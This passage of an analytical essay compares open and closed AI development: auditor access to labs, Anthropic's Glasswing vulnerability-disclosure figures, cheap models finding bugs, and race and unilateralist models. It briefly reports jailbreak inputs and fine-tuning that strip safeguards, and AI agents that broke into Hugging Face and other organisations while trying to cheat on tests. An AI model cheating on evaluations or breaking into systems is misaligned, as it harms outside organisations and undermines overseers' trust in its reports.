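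Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the internals of open models to construct inputs that got past those models' safeguards, and many of the same inputs worked on leading closed models. Fine-tuning, a training method used by developers of both open and closed models, can strip the safeguards from either kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that did this to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service.

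Because AI models often share weaknesses, researchers may not need the newest weights. They could study an older or smaller open model and learn something that applies to frontier models, while criminals would gain little from a model weaker than those already available. But small models may lack the abilities needed for some behaviours, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

### Who gains more from access?

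Anderson's theorem that openness helps attackers and defenders equally assumes that both have to search for the same bugs. Someone who wants an open model to answer dangerous requests doesn't need to search, because removing its safeguards takes few resources and the method is known. Defenders can't undo the removal by studying the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists easier detection of flaws as a benefit of open weights, but notes that developers cannot ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

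The advantage reverses when the danger is a secret loyalty, because only the defenders have to search for it, as with a planted backdoor. A country that fears a corrupt developer therefore has more reason to want open weights than one that fears criminals with a capable model.

The balance is uncertain for other dangers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions may reduce what outsiders can observe without proportionately reducing risk, since capable models appear anyway. This argument is persuasive when a foreign developer is about to publish a similar model, but much less so when the restricted model is well ahead of every open one, because nobody could then get the same abilities elsewhere.

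### Letting auditors in

A closed lab can get some of the benefits of outside scrutiny by admitting a few auditors. In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to its employees'. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

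The terms of the two arrangements differ. The table draws on *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, plus conversations with staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff |
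| Publication | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block | Two reports on agreed subjects |
| What the lab can ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the auditor can reveal about removals | What kind of material is missing and whether the removal was justified | How removals affect its conclusions |

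Auditors with this access can see training records and talk to the people who built the model, which people who only have the downloaded weights cannot do. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also documented how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR then began investigating similar break-ins by Claude models.

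OpenAI's auditors have less freedom. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of auditors, but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also thinks the work of Goodfire, one of the four groups, looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

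In both cases the lab chose its auditors. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic pays directly for the work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

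Auditors also depend on staff being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which republished a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, and auditors can't easily measure how much staff withhold.

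Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. A government could assign auditors to AI labs and pay them from a fee on every developer, so that no lab paid its own auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies instead planned to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

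The number of labs affects how independent their auditors can be. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could criticise one, lose its access there and still have frontier models to study. It can also compare how the two companies handle the same problem. An auditor of a single national project would have neither advantage. However, when there are several labs, each can look for the most lenient auditor. A common rule on who may audit them would make that harder.

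## Once a flaw is found, who can repair it?

A closed lab can repair or withdraw its model for every customer at once, while a flaw in an open-weight model remains in every copy until its owner replaces it. But a closed lab's customers cannot repair the model themselves or keep a version the lab has withdrawn. In ordinary software, AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 suspected flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629.

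### Repairing a model

Someone has to confirm the flaw, make a fix, test it and get it into use. The developer of a closed model does all of this, and customers receive the new version automatically. The developer can also take the model offline in the meantime. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline after the US government's order in June and repaired it with a new classifier. Users had no say over the classifier's side effects, and nobody could go back to the earlier version.

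The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but each organisation that runs the model has to hear about them, download them, test them and switch. A company that fine-tuned the old weights also has to repeat that work on the new ones. A cloud company that rents out the model can update it for all its customers at once, but nobody has a complete list of the copies that others run privately.

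Whether people update depends on whom the flaw hurts. A bank will want to replace a model that leaks its customers' data, but a criminal who values a model for its help with hacking will keep it. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a flawed model and 950 replace it within a month. Replacing it protects those 950 if the flaw is a backdoor, but if the flaw is that the model helps attackers, the remaining 50 copies could do as much harm as before. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could not change the copies of K3 that people had downloaded since July.

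Open weights have the advantage when the developer is unwilling or unable to help. If a closed lab considers a fault unimportant or goes out of business, its customers can only complain, filter the model's answers or leave. A user who has the weights can try to fine-tune the fault away and share the result. Few organisations have the staff for this, and those that do may not be sure the fault is gone, since nobody can read weights like source code. Users with the weights can also keep a version that works. A hospital that has tested a model on its own scans can keep using it until it has tested the successor.

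### Ten thousand serious flaws in a month

There is much more evidence about repairs to ordinary software, largely because of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

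Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. By May, outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the projects and knew of fixes for 75.

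Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's newly launched scanning product, used a weaker public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not report how serious those flaws were or how many the companies left unfixed. But Anthropic's explanation for the difference is plausible. An employee who receives a scan result has the authority to change the code and is paid to do it. A volunteer has to check whether a stranger's report is correct, write a fix in their spare time and agree on when to make the flaw public.

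Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of open-source fixes. It normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it was still early in that period. Its count also missed some fixes that projects made without announcing them. Finally, the maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anderson's proof that openness helps attackers and defenders equally assumes that flaws are repaired instantly, but these repairs were far from instant.

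In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, from June 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but outsiders could hardly settle that question without those details.

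Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret because they would help attackers. It does publish a ledger with a hash, a code computed from the full description of a flaw, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. Outsiders will eventually be able to catch false claims about individual flaws this way, but the ledger does not help them judge the thousands that are still secret.

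### Reports arrive faster than repairs

The table shows how the open-source effort developed, counting flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and fixes are quoted from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the updated dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
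| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of fixed flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers received more than six reports for every flaw they fixed. At the rate they were fixing flaws, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. This estimate is probably too high. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some are false alarms that need no fix. Many were also recent, since the ledger showed only 2,096 reported flaws in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

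Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's figure of 629 may be more accurate. Garrity's search found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, although a catalogued flaw may not have a fix.

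The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of Anthropic's own findings that turned out to be the same bug. Garrity takes the increase as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait, which would mean attackers could be finding them too. But Anthropic marks a flaw that others already knew about as withdrawn, along with findings it has retracted, and withdrawals rose only from 245 to 419.

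Maintainers disagree about how useful the reports are. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanning service and found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Both results can be right, because a tester may confirm that a bug exists while the maintainer decides that no attacker could use it. Other AI tools had also already examined curl's code.

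*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source software and had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service sends unreviewed findings straight to projects that sign up. This speeds up reporting because the maintainers do the checking instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports. OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014 and would probably have struggled to check the findings.

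In March, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for using its models. But credits help only projects that already have people to use them, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out.

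A finished fix still has to reach the people who run the software. On 18 November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project fixed a flaw in Java that could let attackers run their own code on several popular business applications, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Many vendors build their own versions of Java from OpenJDK's code, so each had to release the fix separately, and their customers then had to install it. Amazon fixed its version promptly. Corrected weights would have to pass through a similar chain of cloud companies, fine-tuners and users. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts fixes that projects have made, whether or not users have installed them.

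A second lab that scanned the same code with a similar model would find many of the same flaws and send maintainers another set of reports, so the queue would not get shorter. More developers would speed up repair only if they also paid people to check the findings or built tools that wrote reliable fixes.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to fix bugs before releasing new code. It is less confident about the next few years, when old software will still be full of flaws. Anthropic argues that attackers could gain the advantage then if labs release models carelessly. Giving a model to selected defenders first lets them repair the most important systems before attackers have anything similar.

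In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the company expected similar models to become widely available within six to twelve months. Anthropic said that, for most of the partners, a successful attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

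A head start works best for software like Firefox, where one organisation with paid staff can fix a flaw and send the update to a huge number of users. Most people's lack of access to the model then matters much less, because they still benefit from the repair. A head start helps less with projects that depend on a few volunteers, who may not finish the repairs before it ends.

Open-weight models probably took about seven months to come close to Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July. K3.1 Pro, released in early November, was much better at turning flaws into working attacks, but a high score on one test does not prove that it matches Mythos Preview. The head start was shorter against anyone who could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, which went on sale in June. It was also less exclusive than Anthropic intended, because an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through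 a contractor on the first day.

Restriction also slowed some defenders. Anthropic only later allowed Glasswing partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, supported the project as a founding partner. But in *Introducing Project Glasswing* he warned against leaving the best security tools to the organisations with the most money and staff, and said maintainers had to get them free.

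### One chokepoint

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on limits on who can obtain powerful AI. They call this policy "nonproliferation", after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and consider it brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A cheaper way to train models could defeat it everywhere at once, and the damage would be greatest if society had neglected its other defences.

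Kapoor and Narayanan would instead spread defences across society. A hospital with up-to-date software and good backups is better protected whichever model an attacker uses, and a failure at one hospital does not leave every other hospital exposed. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. For biology, they propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials.

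Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the main training techniques are public and the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones. A government that wanted to preserve that lead would have to restrict open weights, then customers' access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Advanced chips are also scarce, but Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls on them do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

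Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of automated bug-finding. Programs such as fuzzers have long searched code at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when internet worms were new, teenagers could bring down leading websites before defences improved. The best AI models can also write working attacks, which goes well beyond what most fuzzers do.

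The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies. It appeared in late June, while a US government order was keeping Fable 5 offline. The order also cut off defenders who were using Mythos, which supports the argument about chokepoints.

The think tank also argues that restriction draws money and attention away from better defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, while tightening control over AI models. The timing does not show that the tighter control led to the proposed cut. Restricting a model also does not rule out funding repairs, since Anthropic restricted its model and paid for repairs in the same project.

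Both sides accept part of the other's argument. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. They mainly object to permanent controls and to treating a delay as protection.

The weakness of spreading defences is that so many people have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient funding and coordination this takes, which is one reason officials find restriction tempting. The Glasswing backlog is a smaller example of the problem. The 680 projects that received reports had no single point of failure among them, but they had too few people to make the repairs.

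### Could small open models find the same bugs?

Restricting Mythos achieves much less if cheap models that anyone can download already find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether they do. He took two of the bugs Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. For each bug, he gave eight small or cheap models the function containing it, with some background, and asked whether the function was secure.

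All eight models found the FreeBSD bug, a 17-year-old mistake that could give an attacker full control of a machine. One of these models uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, few enough to run on a user's own computer. The OpenBSD bug was harder because it depends on how the system compares very large numbers. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and another model explained it partly. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD bug, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

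A reader then asked whether the models could tell when somebody had fixed the bug. Fort ran the repaired FreeBSD code through seven of them. Only GPT-OSS-120b called it safe in all three runs, while three others reported a flaw every time. A model that flags all code will catch every real bug, but someone has to check its false reports.

Fort also made the search much easier by choosing the right function in advance. For OpenBSD, Fort even suggested in the prompt that the models think about numbers that wrap around, which is central to the bug. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed most of this help. It gave three leading closed models and two open ones the whole file and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. In 40 attempts, the models named the OpenBSD bug as their main finding once and the FreeBSD bug twice, and never explained either completely.

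The models improved greatly when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Two of the closed models then explained most of the FreeBSD bug in all eight attempts, and the open model Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. Knowing where to look therefore mattered a great deal, and the dispute depended on whether a simple program could find the relevant function.

Fort responded in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, by building a scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model describes the file, looks for bugs and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b found the bug in all three runs and did not flag the repaired version. Fort then used a small OpenAI model to scan about 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

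The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of possible bugs, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real and new, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one publicly. These findings answer much of Semgrep's objection for bugs of this type. But the published results include no new attempt at the harder OpenBSD bug, and the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had already discovered in OpenSSL. AISLE and Semgrep both sell security tools, so each has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters.

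Results also vary with the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a common web flaw that lets users open other people's records. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run. The ranking may be unfair to Mythos, because Semgrep scored it with a different method from the other models and it was looking for many kinds of flaw at once.

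Finding a bug is also only part of an attack. Mythos Preview had exploited the FreeBSD bug by splitting the attack across 15 messages. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none suggested this, though several proposed other methods, which he did not test. Fort accepts that writing attacks may still require the strongest models. Defenders rarely need to write attacks, so a lab could restrict that ability with little loss to them.

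### What each side assumes

| Question | Case for restricted release | Case for wide access |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do capabilities spread? | Slowly enough for chosen defenders to use the delay | Within months, whatever the leading labs do |
| How fast do defenders act? | Owners of the most important software can repair it first | Many more organisations would protect themselves with the right tools and money |
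| Does attack or defence gain more? | Attack may gain at first, and defence later | Defence can gain if society invests in it early |

The two sides disagree less on the first question than they seem to. Anthropic expected a lead of six to twelve months, while its critics expect a few months or, in the Stimson Center's case, six to nine. The value of such a lead depends on what defenders do with it. Mozilla and the companies using Claude Security showed that well-staffed owners can fix many flaws in weeks, but seven months was far too short for open-source volunteers.

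There is little evidence yet about whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This may mean most of the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that careful disclosure let defenders fix them in time. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found with their own tools and kept secret.

Since August, Anthropic has been trying a compromise. Business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot instruct it to do anything else, such as write an attack. A person must approve each repair. This lets more defenders use the model while keeping its most dangerous skills out of reach, but Anthropic or the government could still switch it off for everyone. If that happened, a maintainer who also had AISLE's free scanner and an open-weight model could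 keep searching, though with a tool that misses many of the harder bugs.

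## Do more developers make a dangerous mistake more likely?

If any developer can make a dangerous mistake alone, having more developers makes such a mistake more likely, because there is a greater chance that at least one will misjudge the danger. Competition can also push all of them to take less care. But more developers mean more people who know enough to spot a bad decision. These people help most if they have a say before anyone acts.

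### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose several developers have trained similar models that might help people make biological weapons, and each is deciding whether to publish its weights. They all want what is best for the public, but they disagree about the risks. If each decides alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased.

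In the model, a release has a true value V, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each developer estimates V with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so if V is −1, a developer overestimates it by enough to publish 15.9 percent of the time. The formula used for leaks from independent labs also gives the chance that at least one of several developers makes this mistake.

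| True value of the release | One developer publishes | At least one of three | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (very harmful) | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | 40% | 82% |
| +1 (beneficial) | 84% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

The bottom row supports having many developers. A lone developer would wrongly hold back a beneficial release 16 percent of the time, while three developers would almost never all hold it back. The curse also weakens as the harm becomes more obvious. If V were −3, the chance that any of ten developers would publish is only about 1 percent. The greatest danger comes from releases whose harm is hard to judge in advance, as it often is with a new AI capability.

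Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will sometimes be wrong together. If half the variation in their errors came from shared causes, the chance that at least one of ten would publish a release with a value of −1 would fall from 82 to 54 percent. Commercial motives raise that chance, because a company that gains money or prestige from a release may publish even when it suspects it will slightly harm the public.

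Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were wrong, but they are more certain that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a few rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and the descendants of Austin's ruined large areas of farmland.

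### Asking the others first

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone. Developers can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but this may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information.

A developer that cannot consult the others can still set a higher bar for publishing. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others have decided against publishing, which suggests that its own estimate of the release's value is too high. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth for the same reason. In the paper's worked example, two developers should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. With four developers and a true value of −1, the higher bar cuts the chance of publication from 50 to 9 percent.

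The developers could also vote and accept the result. If V is −1, three developers voting by majority would wrongly approve publication 7 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if any one of them could publish alone and 16 percent for a single developer. With ten developers voting, the figure falls to 0.2 percent. Extra developers make this mistake more likely when each can act alone, but less likely when they decide by majority. Voting helps less if the developers tend to make the same errors. If half the variation in their errors is shared, a majority vote among three would be wrong 12 percent of the time, only slightly better than one developer.

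Groups have restrained themselves before. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

Laws can also restrain releases, but national laws may only shift the problem from developers to governments, since the government with the most favorable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, was able to publish Kimi K3 in July 2026 regardless of what American labs or officials thought.

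Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that group members who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of the curse, so it isn't a flaw in every group whose members can act alone. Both replies have some force, but neither removes the worry about AI. Mostly good results in the past are weak evidence about a rare release that could do enormous harm, and companies in a race have little reason to adopt the higher bar.

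### When any developer can block a good step

The curse can also block a good step that needs everyone's agreement. If the step has a true value of +1, each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 40 percent with three developers and 82 percent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

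If each AI lab will join a voluntary agreement to slow down only when all the others do, adding labs makes the agreement harder to reach. A rule that a majority or a government can impose on all labs does not have this problem.

### Cutting corners to win

Developers may also knowingly take risks because they want to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

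In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = μ/(e × n)

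or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten. Halving the enmity between three teams would cut the risk from 67 to 33 percent, more than merging two of them would.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, but only if skill matters much more than haste. Weak teams take the most risks in this case, and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill relative to haste, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. If μ is only 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

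In this model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Labs can see how close their rivals are from public rankings of AI models. The model has an important bias towards a single project, because a lone team in it has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety and never fails. Even without rivals, a real project could cause a disaster because nobody there understood the danger.

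### Why each extra lab speeds up the others

In Gan's November 2026 model, each lab chooses how much of its computing to put into making AI more capable, while the share it uses for safety stays at 5 percent. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures the danger by H, the hazard added up over the whole period, and finds that the required reduction is

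N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later), κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three labs, Gan uses 0.25 percent for r, 0.075 for κ and 0.5 for π. A month's delay then has to lower H by about 0.083. If one rule set the pace for every lab, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because nobody would lose the prize by waiting and the rule would take all the danger into account. A competing lab considers only the third of the danger that falls on itself.

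| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing labs | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |

These figures isolate the effect of rivalry, because Gan assumes that extra labs add no danger at a given pace. With only one lab, the formula gives the same pace as the common rule. This supports having a single project, but only if the people running it don't feel they are racing a foreign one.

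Labs that published every discovery immediately would also slow to the pace of the common rule, partly because each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would take the full danger into account. This is consistent with the finding about harmful information, because learning how close a rival is can make a lab hurry, while having all the rival's discoveries removes the prize for hurrying. However, a single overoptimistic lab could publish something it should not.

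### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Besides the 18 months and the 75 percent, Gan assumes that three competing labs spend 50 percent of their computing on research, and sets κ so that the model reproduces this figure. The algebra shows that adding labs makes each one less willing to wait, whatever numbers Gan chooses. This leads to faster research only if the danger added for each month saved increases with speed. Gan also finds that total risk still rises when each lab brings its own danger, but calculates this only for up to five labs and does not prove that it always holds.

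A common rule reduces risk much more when the starting risk is high. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if racing carries a 75 percent chance, and by 21 points if racing carries a 25 percent chance. If the race would take less than about 13 months, the labs would not choose the assumed 50 percent at any value of κ.

Delay also helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without safety progress, a slower pace in the model would just prolong the danger, and the labs would not slow down even under a common rule. Anyone who doubts that labs can learn much about safety in a few extra years should therefore doubt that delay helps.

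Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less than doing both. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, the risk from three competing labs would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits and internal controls but not speed, to reduce the danger without slowing the race.

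### Competing on safety

Neither race model includes competition between labs to be safer, though real labs sometimes compete this way. Forethought expects labs to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can usually tell when a chatbot is unreliable, but they can't easily find out whether a lab skipped a test for a rare but catastrophic fault.

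Amodei says competition for staff helps good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become more interested in it. On his blog, Mowshowitz calls this mechanism useful but doubts the strategy behind it. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead also makes its rivals hurry, and that a lab could set a good example from second place.

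In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI's chief executive also matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But a lab risks much less by supporting a slowdown than by being the first to slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs had warned that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which asked for tools that could slow all frontier labs together.

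Having several labs may also help expose mistakes. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic said a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The timing suggests that one company's admission encouraged others to check or speak up. But Google didn't disclose three break-ins from May until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. These cases also show that several labs can make the same kind of mistake before anyone corrects it.

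Fewer outsiders would be able to recognise a single project's mistakes. Forethought adds that teams inside the project might still race one another, and that leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial time.

### Could regulation restrain several labs?

Rules that apply to every lab could reduce racing between labs without merging them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that this is feasible because frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips, so regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 large companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for goods under nuclear export controls. Under this proposal, developers would notify the government before large training runs and eventually need its approval. Those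 that refused could lose access to advanced chips.

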